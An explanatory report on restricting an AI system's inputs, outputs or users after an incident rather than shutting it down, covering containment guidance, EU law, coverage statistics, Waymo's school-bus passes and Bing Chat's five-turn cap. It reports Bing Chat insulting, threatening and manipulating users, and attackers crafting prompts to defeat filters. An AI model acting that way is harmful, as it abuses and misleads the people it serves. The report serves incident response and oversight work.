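# Restricting an AI system's inputs, outputs or users after an incident, and when to shut it down instead

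## What it means to throttle an AI system

Throttling an AI system means restricting what it accepts, what it produces or whom it serves to contain a harm, while the rest of the system stays in service. Operators can do this with most commercial AI because they keep the model on servers they control. People use it over the internet, either in an app or through an application programming interface (API), a connection that other companies use to build their own products. Every request and every answer passes through the operator's software. If a chatbot begins to give dangerous advice, or an image generator begins to produce sexual pictures of real people, the operator can change how the system responds, starting with the next request.

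Instead of throttling an AI system, an operator can disable it or roll it back. Disabling takes the whole system, or the whole affected model, out of service for everyone. Rolling back replaces the current version of the model or its instructions with an earlier one. Engineers often use "throttling" more narrowly, to mean capping the number of requests per minute. In this report, it includes such caps when they serve to contain a harm, as well as other restrictions on inputs, outputs or users.

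A throttle depends on a harm pattern, which is a characteristic that the harmful interactions share and the operator can detect, such as the length of the conversation or the age of the user. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that an image generator receives a million requests a day, that 1,000 of them lead to harmful pictures, and that 900 of those 1,000 ask for pictures of real people. If the operator refuses every request for a picture of a real person, it blocks 90% of the harmful interactions. This percentage is the throttle's coverage. If 100,000 of the 999,000 legitimate requests also ask for real people, the operator loses about 10% of legitimate use, which is the collateral loss. Some refused users will reword the request, open another account or find another feature that makes the same picture. This is called displacement, and it reduces the real coverage to below 90%.

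A throttle keeps people away from the fault that produces the harm but does not fix it. This fault, the root cause, can be in the model, its instructions, its data or its surrounding software.

### Where throttling ends and other measures begin

Whether a restriction throttles or disables a system depends on what one counts as the system. A company that switches off a chatbot's image generation but leaves it answering in text has throttled the chatbot, though to someone who used it only for images, this looks like a shutdown. The useful test is whether the operator has left a substantial part of the service running because it believes that part is safe.

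Rollback replaces the system with an earlier version instead of restricting its inputs, outputs or users, so it helps only if the earlier version lacked the fault. Operators can combine rollback with throttling, for example by moving most customers to an older model and keeping a few critical ones on the current model.

Rate limits cause more confusion, because a company can use the same software to ration scarce computing power and to contain a harm. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023), a paper from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, describes a hypothetical company that raises the number of prompts a customer may send each hour. The higher limit makes autonomous agents practical for the first time. These are programs that call the model repeatedly to pursue a goal. Journalists then discover that somebody is using such agents to destabilise a small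 country's government. The company restores the old limit for everyone except pre-approved critical customers, such as emergency services, and lifts it some months later, after identifying the culprits. Whatever the original limit was for, the restored one is a throttle, because the company imposes it in response to a harm and removes it when the harm is under control, rather than when more computing power becomes available.

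The term also excludes safeguards that a system has had since launch. Nearly every commercial model comes with filters and training to refuse certain requests, and these are part of the product's design. A throttle is a later change that the operator makes because harm got past the original safeguards. Tightening an existing filter after an incident therefore counts as throttling.

### Input, output and population

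An operator can restrict a running AI system's inputs, outputs or users. Restricting inputs means refusing or cutting short some of what users send, as Microsoft did when it capped the length of conversations with its Bing chatbot. Restricting outputs means blocking some of what the system produces, as Google did when it stopped its Gemini model from making images of people. An agent's outputs include its actions, such as browsing the web or running code. Restricting users means limiting who can use the system or one of its features, as xAI did when it made the image tool of its chatbot Grok available only to paying users.

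An operator can enforce a restriction in four places. One is the interface, the app or API itself, which suits restrictions on input that a program can count or recognise by form. For example, it can end a conversation after a set number of turns or stop accepting uploaded photographs. The interface acts quickly and makes few mistakes, but it cannot filter messages by meaning.

When a restriction depends on the meaning of a request or answer, operators use a classifier, a smaller automated system that scores requests, answers or both and blocks those it rates as harmful. Classifiers let some harmful material through and block some that is harmless.

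Operators restrict the user population through the account system, which holds what they know about a customer, such as age, country, payment and past conduct. These restrictions work only as well as the operator can identify people. O'Brien and colleagues point out that paying customers are fairly easy to identify and group, but the people who use a customer's app may be hard to tell apart without identity checks and an agreement to share data.

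The fourth place to apply a throttle is the model. An operator can add a line to the hidden instructions that precede every conversation, telling the model to decline requests about a subject, or train the model further so that it declines them. Adding a line takes minutes, but models do not always follow instructions. Further training takes longer, and if it removes the fault altogether, it is a repair rather than a throttle.

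One restriction may use several of these layers. To stop an image generator from depicting people, an operator might instruct the model to decline such requests, and also run one classifier on the requests and another on the finished pictures. Some operators pass a blocked request to a fallback model, a less capable model that answers in place of the main one, instead of refusing it. This reduces the collateral loss because the user still gets an answer.

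### The toolkit of 2023

In September 2023, O'Brien and colleagues found very little public work on what a company should do once a dangerous model was already in use. Most research dealt with testing before release. They proposed a set of "deployment corrections" in five categories, within a four-part process (preparation, monitoring, execution and recovery) adapted from cybersecurity. They use "throttle" only for limits on frequency, but the term here covers nearly everything on their list short of shutdown.

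| Category | Measures | What it restricts |
|---|---|---|
| User restrictions | Blocking particular users or groups; serving only an approved list | Population |
| Frequency limits | Caps on prompts, on the model's calls to other software, on the number of users, on the number of applications built on the model | Input, output or population |
| Capability limits | A smaller context window (the amount of text the model can process at once); automatic session resets; no fine-tuning by customers; output filters; removal of dangerous capabilities; limits on autonomous action | Mostly input and output |
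| Use-case limits | Bans on high-stakes applications; narrower versions of the model; no web browsing or other tools | Mostly output and population |
| Shutdown | Removal from the market; cutting the power; destroying the model; a moratorium until independent reviewers approve its return | Everything |

Removing dangerous capabilities doesn't quite fit in that list, since it aims at the root cause. The paper partly concedes this in a footnote, which explains that training a model on human ratings, the usual method, steers it away from dangerous answers without removing its ability to produce them.

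The measures are meant to be combined, and the choice depends on the threat. An output filter suits a model that might reveal the design of a pathogen, because a single answer can do the damage. A frequency cap suits mass-produced misinformation, because the damage grows with volume. Some measures require a human decision, while others can trigger automatically, which matters when a failure unfolds faster than people can meet to discuss it.

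Other companies build products on a model, and a shutdown breaks those products. The paper gives this dependence as the reason to throttle a model, even though a shutdown is simpler and stops everything. In some industries, a shutdown could lead to deaths or serious economic damage. The developer also loses customers to competitors, who may be less careful, so a company that can only shut its model down will hesitate to act. Narrower, less disruptive measures make it easier to act early. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours and Meta withdrew its science model Galactica after three days, and O'Brien and colleagues observe that neither had been available long enough for much to depend on it. They expect companies to become less willing to withdraw a model as more customers rely on it.

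Two early withdrawals do little to test this argument about incentives, but it is plausible. It also implies, as the paper partly acknowledges, that dependence makes throttling disruptive too. If an operator shrinks the context window, every prompt longer than the new limit fails, and so does any product that relies on long prompts. The paper therefore recommends that developers write the right to impose restrictions into their contracts and agree beforehand with critical customers on a substitute, such as an older model, ordinary software or a human operator.

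The paper recommends a low threshold for gentle measures such as output filtering and a high one for shutdown, because an unnecessary filter does little harm compared with an unnecessary shutdown. Staff who see too many false alarms also start to ignore real ones. The paper distinguishes containment, which stops a harm from spreading, from remediation, which fixes its source. If someone is using a model to design a pathogen, closing that person's account is containment. If the design is already in circulation, containment of that incident has failed, but restricting the model to an approved list of users may still prevent the next one while the developer works on a fix.

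Two further scenarios in the paper describe cases where throttling is not enough. In one, attackers use a leaked model to devise prompts that defeat another company's filters faster than its staff can patch them. The company considers keeping the service open to approved customers, but concludes that the attackers could hijack those customers' accounts and removes the model entirely. In the other, a model starts returning answers that have nothing to do with the questions. An automatic rule cuts off everyone except a short list of essential users, but about 15% of their requests still receive unrelated answers, so the security team shuts the model down before dawn without waiting for the chief executive to wake up. Both scenarios are invented, so they are evidence only of the paper's reasoning. That reasoning is sound, though, because throttling makes sense only if the operator can find a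 restricted form of the service that is safe to run.

These restrictions also work only while the developer controls access to the model's weights, the numbers produced by training that anyone with suitable hardware can use to run a copy. Once a developer publishes the weights, or a thief takes them, other people can run the model without filters, accounts or usage limits. O'Brien and colleagues therefore exclude openly released models such as Llama 2 from their framework and call the restrictions largely unenforceable for them. A partner company that holds a copy of the weights poses a milder version of the problem, which a contract can address. An appendix to the paper suggests that cloud companies could identify and switch off harmful deployments of models outside the developer's control, because most large deployments run in their data centres. That would reach large operators but not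 people running a small copy on a private machine.

The paper is about catastrophes, meaning harms on the scale of several million deaths. Most incidents in which companies have throttled a system were far smaller. The same measures work well enough for smaller incidents, but the thresholds for using them should be different, because an operator that fears a pandemic should accept much more collateral loss than one whose product has embarrassed it.

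### Present guidance on containment

Current advice for companies puts more weight on speed. Microsoft's *Incident response readiness for AI systems*, a set of recommendations for organisations that run AI, divides the response into three stages. In the first hour, the operator restricts inputs, outputs and users by blocking known bad inputs, activating content filters and limiting access. Over the first 24 hours, it uses automated analysis to find related variants and extends the measures to cover them. In the following days or weeks, it fixes the fault at source by updating classifiers, adjusting the model or changing the system around it. Microsoft's test of readiness is whether an organisation has at least one containment measure that it can carry out within 60 minutes of declaring an incident, without first knowing the cause.

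That last clause reflects how AI systems fail. In ordinary software, a fault usually sits in particular lines of code, and an engineer can replay the failure to check that a patch works. An AI model may answer the same prompt differently tomorrow, and a bad answer may result from training data, retrieved documents and the user's words together. Microsoft adds on its security blog that a gap in a classifier can let out thousands of harmful answers before a human reviewer sees one, so an operator that waits for a diagnosis will act too late. The company also asks for a watch period after every stage, since a single successful test proves little about a system whose behaviour varies.

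The blog recommends lists of blocked words or prompts only for triage, calling them "a losing proposition as a permanent solution" because adversaries adapt. In the terms above, a block list has high coverage on the day an operator writes it and loses coverage as displacement sets in. The second stage is largely an attempt to keep up with that displacement. Microsoft offers no incident data to show that the three stages reduce harm, so the scheme is professional advice from a firm with long experience of security incidents and experience of a few well-known AI incidents.

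Much of this descends from cybersecurity, where the choice between a partial and a full shutdown is an old problem. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) treated it most concretely in 2012. NIST's *Computer Security Incident Handling Guide* names disabling certain functions alongside shutting a system down as possible decisions, and gives six criteria for choosing a containment strategy:

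- the potential damage to resources, or theft of them
- the need to preserve evidence
- the availability of the service, including to outside parties
- the time and resources that the strategy requires
- its effectiveness, meaning partial or full containment
- its duration, from an emergency workaround that staff remove after four hours to a permanent solution

Two of these criteria closely match ones for throttling: effectiveness corresponds to coverage, and availability to collateral loss. Duration probably deserves more attention than AI companies give it, because a restriction with no end date can take the place of a repair without anyone noticing.

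NIST has since replaced the guide with *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025). The new guide drops the detailed instructions, including the six-point list, on the grounds that techniques now change too often, and differ too much between organisations, for a static document. It keeps the core of the list, however. It defines containment as preventing an incident from expanding, and advises organisations to set their containment criteria in advance, according to the type of incident, risk factors such as the importance of the affected asset and the prospects of recovery, and how long the measure will last. It also warns that every strategy has trade-offs. For instance, leaving an attacker active to learn more delays the return to normal service.

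Both editions concern attacks on computer systems, with examples such as ransomware and stolen passwords. A chatbot that encourages a teenager to self-harm may involve no attacker or breach, so the criteria apply to it by analogy. NIST's *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025) is closer to the subject, but it is also about cybersecurity. It was published as a preliminary draft in December 2025, and NIST is still reviewing the comments on it.

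### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act makes some of this a legal duty. *Article 20*, in the European Commission's text of the Act as consolidated on 27 July 2026, requires the provider of a high-risk AI system to act immediately if it has reason to think the system breaches the Act. The provider must make the system comply, withdraw it, disable it or recall it, "as appropriate", and must tell distributors and, where applicable, the organisations that use the system. If the system also presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, the provider must investigate the causes at once and inform the authorities.

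"Restrict" is not one of those options. On a plain reading, a throttle can still satisfy the article if the restricted system conforms to the Act, and the phrase "as appropriate" leaves the first choice to the provider. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 20* page, the duty starts on 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring and credit scoring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in the regulated products covered by Annex I, such as machinery.

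The European Commission's *Article 93* text allows the Commission, where necessary and appropriate, to request measures from providers of general-purpose models, the kind behind most chatbots. It can ask a provider to comply with its obligations, mitigate a risk, or restrict the model's availability on the market, withdraw it or recall it. It can request mitigation only if an evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk across the Union. Springlex's *Article 93 Power to request measures* gives the Act's definition of making a model available, which is supplying it for distribution or use on the Union market in the course of business. Limiting that supply is closest to restricting the population of users, for instance by excluding a class of customers. A filter on outputs would more naturally count as mitigation.

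Neither article states how much of a harm a restriction must address before it can replace withdrawal, but Article 93 allows negotiation. The AI Office, the Commission's supervisory body for such models, may open a structured dialogue with the provider before the Commission requests anything. If the provider of a model with systemic risk then offers to mitigate that risk, the Commission can make the offer binding and declare that it has no further grounds for action. A company could therefore propose its own throttle and become legally bound to keep it.

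## The evidence that a restriction covers the harm

A throttle can replace a shutdown only if it stops enough of the harm, and how much is enough depends on the stakes. Let *L* be the harm the system does each day if nobody acts, and *V* the daily value of its legitimate use, both in the same unit, such as dollars. Let *c* be the throttle's coverage, *b* its collateral loss, and *m* the share of all harm that it displaces. Disabling the system ends the harm and gives up all legitimate use, so it costs *V* a day. A throttle leaves the uncovered and displaced harm in place and gives up part of the legitimate use, so it costs

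(1 − *c* + *m*)*L* + *bV*

With the invented values *L* = 100, *V* = 40, *b* = 0.1 and *m* = 0.02, a throttle with 95% coverage leaves 7 in remaining harm and 4 in lost use. The total loss is 11, compared with 40 for disabling the system, so the throttle is better. At 60% coverage, the remaining harm is 42 and the total loss is 46, so the operator should disable the system. The two options have equal losses at 66% coverage.

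This break-even point is *c* = 1 + *m* − (1 − *b*)*V*/*L*, and it rises with the harm. If the system does 1,000 units of harm a day instead of 100, the throttle needs coverage of more than 98.4%. Above 1,800 units even full coverage is not enough, because the displaced 2% of the harm and the lost use add up to a greater loss than a shutdown. The throttle needs much less coverage when the harm is mild. At *L* = 20, disabling the system causes twice the loss of doing nothing, while the throttle with 60% coverage causes a loss of only 12.4, less than either.

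When the harm outweighs the value of the use, as in the first example, missing a harmful request does more damage than wrongly blocking a legitimate one. In that example, raising collateral loss by 20 percentage points adds 8 to the daily cost, while losing 20 points of coverage adds 20. An operator unsure where the harm ends should therefore usually make the restriction too wide rather than too narrow. The same reasoning supports giving a classifier a safety margin.

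The formula adds up days as if later good ones could make up for a bad one, which is false if the harm is a death. An operator that faces irreversible harm might instead set a limit on the harm it will let through, and reject any throttle that would let through more, however valuable the service is.

It also assumes that *L* is known. Uncertainty about *L* would matter little if the operator's errors averaged out, but an operator that underestimates the harm will often overestimate coverage too. Suppose it knows of 100 units of harm a day, 95 of them within the pattern, and another 50 units outside the pattern go unreported. The true harm is then 150 units a day and the true coverage is 63%. The total loss with the throttle is 62 a day, not 11, and the operator should have disabled the system.

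A shutdown can also displace harm, because users may go to another provider. If a tenth of the harm reappears elsewhere, society's total loss from disabling the system rises from 40 to 50, and the throttle with 60% coverage becomes the better choice. O'Brien and colleagues worried about this kind of shift to less careful competitors. But any company that would rather stay open can make the same argument, so those that do should provide evidence of where their users would go.

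### Why coverage estimates run high

Operators estimate a restriction's coverage by working out what share of known incidents it would have blocked. That estimate tends to be too high, partly because reports cluster where people look. After a newspaper publishes a chatbot's bizarre answer, other people try similar prompts and report what they get, and staff search the logs for words from the first complaint. A user who received a wrong but plausible drug dose may never find out. The known incidents can then look alike because everyone searched in the same place.

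The other reason is that the operator found the pattern in the same incidents it uses to calculate coverage. Every interaction has hundreds of features, such as its hour, language, length, subject and country, and some of them will match most of the incidents by chance. If a feature is unrelated to the harm and half of all interactions have it, the chance that it appears in at least 15 of 20 incidents is about 2%. An analyst who checks 200 such features should expect about four of them to appear in at least three-quarters of the incidents.

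The remedy is to test the pattern on cases that weren't used to find it. Machine-learning researchers separate data in a similar way when they study a model's mistakes. *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* (2025) explains that a modern model fits its training data almost perfectly, so its few mistakes there reveal little about how it will fail on new data. The paper's method therefore looks for groups of errors in a separate validation set. An operator also needs to separate the incidents that suggested the pattern from the incidents that test it. The simplest way is to split by date, for example by finding the pattern in September's reports and measuring coverage on October's.

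Splitting the reports by date guards against lucky matches, but both months' reports come from people looking in the same places. To remove that bias, the operator has to have people judge a random sample of interactions, whether or not anyone complained about them. This takes a lot of work when harm is rare. If one request in 1,000 is harmful, as in the image generator of the previous section, reviewers must read about 20,000 requests to find 20 harmful ones. If an automatic record catches every failure of a certain kind, using it takes less work.

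None of this testing is possible in the first hour of an incident, which is why Microsoft's staged response begins with blocks and the search for variants comes afterwards. An operator can impose a throttle based on a guess, but it needs to test the throttle before using it to justify keeping the system open.

### How many cases are enough

Suppose the operator has a random sample of *n* new harmful cases, and all of them fit the pattern. Some harmful interactions may still lie outside it. If a share *q* does, the chance of drawing *n* cases that all lie inside is (1 − *q*)ⁿ. Statisticians conventionally rule out values of *q* that would make the observed result less than 5% likely. The largest value that survives is

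*q* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

which is close to 3/*n* once *n* reaches 20 or so.

| New cases, all inside the pattern | Harm that could still lie outside it (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |

Even if all twenty cases examined fit the restricted pattern, up to about 14% of harmful interactions could still escape the restriction. If one of the twenty falls outside the pattern, that upper limit rises to about 22%.

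Whether 14% is tolerable depends on how the throttle compares with a shutdown. In the example with 100 units of daily harm, the throttle is the better choice as long as no more than 34% of the harm lies outside the pattern, and eight random cases are enough to show that. With 1,000 units, no more than 1.6% may lie outside, which takes 186 cases to show. Serious harms therefore require many more cases, but there are usually fewer to examine. An operator with five grave incidents can't show by counting that its throttle is good enough, so it needs a reason why the harm cannot happen outside the restriction. For example, a chatbot that can no longer make images can't make sexual images of anyone.

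The limits in the table assume random sampling, so 300 press reports do not give 99% confidence. The limits also describe how people used the system before the throttle. Displacement begins after the throttle, so the operator has to measure it separately.

### Can people describe where a model fails?

Before testing a pattern, someone has to put it into words. An error slice is a group of inputs on which a model does unusually badly. Algorithms can sort a model's mistakes into candidate slices, and a person then describes what the members of a slice have in common. Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023), in *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, checked how often such descriptions are right.

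Researchers trained a small image-recognition model on photographs of everyday scenes and collected its results for five kinds of object (airplanes, trains, giraffes, skis and broccoli). They counted a mistake when the model failed to detect an object that was in the picture. Two algorithms, Domino and PlaneSpot, each produced 20 groups of photographs on which the model made many mistakes. For comparison, the researchers made another 20 groups by picking mistakes at random. Fifteen computer science students with some knowledge of machine learning each looked at 12 groups, without knowing which method had produced them, and wrote down where they thought the model failed.

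This gave 180 descriptions. The researchers then looked for new photographs that matched each one and measured the model's accuracy on them. They counted a description as correct if accuracy was at least 20 percentage points lower than for that object in general. They found the 15 matching photographs needed for a test for 136 descriptions, and 70 of the 136 (51%) were correct. The share correct was 35% for the random groups, 49% for PlaneSpot and 73% for Domino. Only Domino's lead over the random groups was statistically significant.

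Descriptions that seemed to fit well were no more reliable. Participants had marked how many of the 20 photographs in a group matched their description. When at least 15 did, the description was correct 60% of the time, compared with 61% for all the algorithms' groups. Johnson and colleagues suspect this is because the algorithms pick out photographs with many mistakes, so a group might contain a dozen fenced giraffes that the model missed and none that it detected. A file of complaints has the same flaw, since people don't complain about interactions that went well. An operator should therefore also look at harmless interactions that fit the pattern, which it has to do anyway to estimate collateral loss.

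People also disagreed about how to describe the groups. Three participants described each one, and all three meant the same thing, such as broccoli on pizza, for only 25% of the algorithms' groups. They gave three different answers for 30%. Two teams at one company could easily draw different restrictions from the same incidents. Johnson and colleagues suggest that a team use such disagreement to discuss several candidate descriptions, and an operator could also test each description on new cases.

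A study of fifteen students and one small model is weak evidence, and engineers who know their own system may do better. But the test was more lenient than a restriction requires. A description passed if the model did worse on the group it described, even if most mistakes were outside that group. For example, if a model misses the object in 30% of all photographs, and in half of the 10% that fit a description, the description is correct, but a restriction based on it would cover only a sixth of the mistakes.

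*GH-ESD* (2025) refines earlier algorithms in a way that is useful to an operator. It starts from a stated hypothesis and scores how strongly each case fits it from 0 to 1, instead of only recording whether it fits. It accepts the hypothesis only if errors rise consistently with the score, so a chance match is less likely to pass. For example, the hypothesis that a car's camera misses stop signs in snow would pass only if the camera missed more signs in heavier snow.

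*HiBug2* (2025) describes an experiment on a model that often misclassified pictures of sitting white teddy bears. After further training on such pictures, the model improved on them and also on overlapping groups, perhaps because the groups shared a weakness. If so, the fault also affected other pictures, and a restriction covering only sitting white teddy bears would have missed some of the harm.

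The same paper reports finding no standard way to evaluate these methods, and the choice of measure matters here. *CB-SLICE* (2026) favours groups whose members all fail in the same way, even if this splits one large failure into several small groups. That suits an engineer repairing one fault at a time. An operator trying to contain a harm has the opposite priority, because a restriction that covers only one of the small groups leaves the others open. The paper also scores its results against failure groups that researchers already knew about, a practice Johnson and colleagues had criticised because nobody has the full list in real use.

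Most of this research is on image recognition, where researchers can tell whether the model was wrong by checking a label. It is often harder to tell whether a chatbot's answer caused harm, so the success rates for chatbots could well be lower.

### Waymo and Austin's school buses

Waymo, a subsidiary of Google's parent company Alphabet, runs driverless taxis in Austin, Texas. A school district there asked Waymo for a precisely defined restriction, and Waymo refused. Texas law requires vehicles to stop for a school bus that is loading or unloading children with its red lights flashing. In the autumn of 2025, Waymo's cars repeatedly drove past such buses.

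In September, somebody in Atlanta filmed a Waymo car passing a stopped school bus. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US regulator for vehicle safety, opened an investigation on 17 October. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) lists "Media Reports" as the prompt. The Atlanta incident also led the Austin Independent School District (Austin ISD) to check its own bus camera footage. Its bus drivers had reported nothing, the district's assistant police chief, Travis Pickford, said in FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times*. But by late October the cameras had recorded 12 illegal passes, according to NewsNation's *Waymo vehicles illegally pass school buses 19 times this year, videos show*. All 519 of the district's buses carry such cameras, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo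 Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*, and a district without them might have counted no illegal passes.

On 5 November, Waymo told the district that it had updated its software. On 20 November, the district's lawyers replied with Austin ISD's *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066* (2025), which now counted 19 passes since the start of the school year, about 1.5 a week, including five after Waymo's assurance. In one, a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road. The lawyers demanded that Waymo stop operating from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3:00 to 7:00 p.m. until it had made deeper changes and could guarantee compliance with the law.

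Four days later, Topka (2025), the director of NHTSA's defects office, asked Waymo in *School Bus Follow Up Austin* whether it had paused or planned to. Waymo had not, and when it announced a recall on 5 December it repeated that it would not, as Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reported. Atlanta's district made a similar request, according to Education Week (2026). The city of Austin could not impose a pause because Texas has barred cities from regulating autonomous vehicles since 2017.

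The district could tell without statistics that the pause would have very high coverage, because a car can pass a loading school bus only when buses are running, and the requested hours were when they were busiest. The pause would not have covered field trips and midday runs. The collateral loss would have been large. The pause would have taken up just over eight hours of each school day, or about a quarter of the hours in a week. Because those hours include both rush hours, Waymo would probably have lost more than a quarter of its rides.

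Waymo's objection was about the size of the harm. Pickford said the company disagreed with the district's assessment of the risk. In CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*, Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, said that its cars safely handled thousands of encounters with school buses every week, that none of the incidents had involved a collision, and that the company was confident it did better than human drivers. "I don't think people should expect perfection," a Waymo manager told ABC News in a report by Good Morning America.

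The comparison with human drivers is the strongest of these reasons, because during a pause some passengers would have travelled in cars with human drivers, who also pass school buses. The district had mailed more than 6,700 citations for this since August, and Waymo's 19 were about 0.3% of them. If human drivers do it more often per encounter than Waymo's cars do, the pause could have increased the danger. But the 0.3% doesn't show that they do, because Waymo's cars are also a small share of the traffic. Neither Peña's statement nor Waymo's recall filing gives the rate per encounter for either group, so an outsider can't check the claim. Pickford also pointed out that human drivers tend not to reoffend after a ticket, while Waymo's cars kept doing so.

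Waymo chose to repair the software and keep its full service running. It described the fault in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which covered 3,067 vehicles. A feature moved the cars out of the way of buses and other priority vehicles. After a software release dated 20 August, which reached most of the fleet in mid-September, the software could treat a car that had stopped for a school bus as blocking the bus, and make it drive on. Waymo installed the fix between 5 and 17 November. The district dated the latest of its 19 passes to 14 November, so the five passes after Waymo's letter may have involved cars that did not yet have the update. Those passes therefore did not establish the district's belief that the fix had failed, but Waymo had little evidence that it had worked.

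In the filing, Waymo linked 12 citations to the fault, but the district alone had counted 19 passes, so the diagnosis explained at most 63% of them. The district had recorded its first pass in the first week of school, well before the faulty release was in wide use, and some videos showed cars that never stopped for the bus. The update also contained other improvements for school buses, so it may have helped with some of the passes the fault did not explain.

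Later violations show how well the fix worked on new cases. In early December, the district lent Waymo seven buses and a car park for four hours of trials with two cars, and two or three more violations followed. The count reached 24 by mid-January, and in March Pickford told The Texas Tribune (2026) that the total was 25 tickets. That is six violations in roughly 16 weeks, compared with 19 in the previous 13 or so. Allowing for school holidays, the rate fell by around 70%. This supports Waymo's claim of a material improvement, but not its claim in December that the fixes were sufficient. The numbers are small, though, and the number of Waymo cars on the road may have changed.

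One of the later passes had a different cause. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed it in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). On 12 January, a Waymo car stopped for a bus and asked a remote human assistant in Michigan whether the bus's signals were active. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past. Five other vehicles also passed the stopped bus, which lends some support to Waymo's point about human drivers. But the pause the district had asked for would have prevented the Waymo car's pass, which happened at 7:55 a.m., within the requested hours, even though nobody had identified its cause in November. Restricting the circumstances of a harm works whatever the cause, including faults that engineers have not found and so cannot repair.

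Waymo could have paused briefly and set a test for reopening. To show with 95% confidence that its cars failed in fewer than one encounter in 1,000, it needed about 3,000 encounters in a row without a failure. Four hours in a car park could not supply that many, but by its own account Waymo had thousands every week across the country, so it could have collected them elsewhere in a week or two. In another recall, which covered 3,791 vehicles, Waymo has since changed its operations without waiting for a repair. NHTSA records those changes, made on 20 April 2026, as an interim remedy.

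Later in 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry, covering 2,895 vehicles, into whether the school-bus recall had worked. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports the agency's statement that most of the incidents occurred after the date of the fix. Austin's tickets alone would not produce that majority, so the agency was presumably counting other incidents too. Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* reports that the agency also wants to establish what caused the later incidents. Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March 2026. If the problem did end then, a pause on the district's terms would have lasted about four months, far longer than either side had reason to expect in November.

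## Bing Chat's limit on conversation length

In February 2023, ten days after launching a chatbot in its Bing search engine, Microsoft limited every conversation with it to five turns. A turn is one question and one reply. The chatbot, which ran on a language model from OpenAI, had insulted and threatened some of its first users, and Microsoft had found that long conversations could cause this behavior. Microsoft kept the service open and raised the limit in steps over the next three and a half months.

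### The hostile replies and the cap

Microsoft launched the chatbot on 7 February for people on a waiting list, and within days they were posting its stranger replies online. Willison's blog post *Bing* (2023) collects several. When one user asked where *Avatar: The Way of Water* was showing, the chatbot insisted that the year was 2022 and the film was not out yet. The user kept correcting it, and it answered "You are wasting my time and yours" and asked for an apology. When an Associated Press reporter questioned it about its past mistakes, it compared the reporter to Hitler, Pol Pot and Stalin and claimed to have evidence linking the reporter to a murder, according to the agency's account in NBC DFW's *Bing's AI Chatbot Has Insulted People's Looks and Compared Them to Hitler*. *Bing Unbound*, a roundup of such conversations, includes one in which the chatbot told a New York Times reporter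 that it loved him and that he did not love his wife.

On 15 February, Microsoft wrote in *The new Bing & Edge – Learning from our first week* that the trouble arose in sessions of 15 or more questions. It suggested two causes: a very long session could confuse the model about which question it was answering, and the model sometimes copied the user's tone. Microsoft thought most users would never see this because it took a lot of prompting, but a few sessions had lasted two hours.

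Microsoft introduced the cap on 17 February, according to TweakTown's *Microsoft slaps limitations on Bing Chat after AI produces concerning answers*. The cap allowed 5 turns per session and 50 per day. After the fifth turn, the user had to start a new topic, and the software cleared the earlier conversation. In *The new Bing & Edge – Updates to Chat*, Microsoft justified the cap by saying that the vast majority of users found their answers within five turns and that only about 1% of conversations had 50 or more messages.

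That 1% understates the share of conversations that the cap would cut short. If Microsoft counted both sides' messages, 50 messages make 25 turns, so the figure leaves out every conversation of 6 to 24 turns. Microsoft did not publish a number for those, though its logs must have contained the data.

### Why length changes the replies

A language model keeps no memory of a conversation between replies, so the operator's software sends it the text again at every turn. Microsoft's *The new Bing* (2023) explains that Bing's model received the new question, the recent conversation, Microsoft's hidden instructions and the top search results. The instructions stay the same length while the conversation grows. If the instructions run to 1,000 words and each turn adds 250 (both numbers are invented), the instructions make up half of the combined text after four turns and a sixth after 20.

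Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*, measured how quickly a chatbot stops following its instructions. They had two copies of a chatbot talk to each other, each with its own instruction, such as always to reply in French. In each of eight rounds, they swapped the latest message for a test question and scored how well the answer followed the instruction. Over 200 conversations with Meta's model LLaMA2-chat-70B, the scores fell significantly within eight rounds. The chatbot also began to follow the other copy's instruction, which it could learn only from that copy's messages. This resembles the copying of tone that Microsoft had described.

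The researchers suspected attention, the mechanism by which a model weighs all the earlier text when it chooses the next word. The weights add up to one, so new text takes weight away from old text. In one part of a smaller model, the total weight on the instruction stayed roughly level while the chatbot wrote a reply, then dropped sharply at the next turn. If only the amount of text mattered, the decline would have been smooth, so the other speaker's words seem to matter too. The link between attention and behaviour is a hypothesis, but a method that raised the model's attention to its instructions also helped it follow them. Li and colleagues used models that are now old, but *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) cites newer work that found the same decline across several model architectures.

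During long sessions, Bing's model also sometimes failed to distinguish between its own answers, the search results and the user's questions, according to gHacks' *Microsoft increases Bing Chat turns to 200/20 per day*.

A turn limit interrupts all of this because it deletes the accumulated text, whatever the text is about. A topic filter would have had trouble with the *Avatar* conversation, which began with cinema times. The problem also didn't easily carry over to a new session. A user could open one at once, but it started with fresh instructions and without the quarrel, unless the user pasted it in.

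### Bad replies in short conversations

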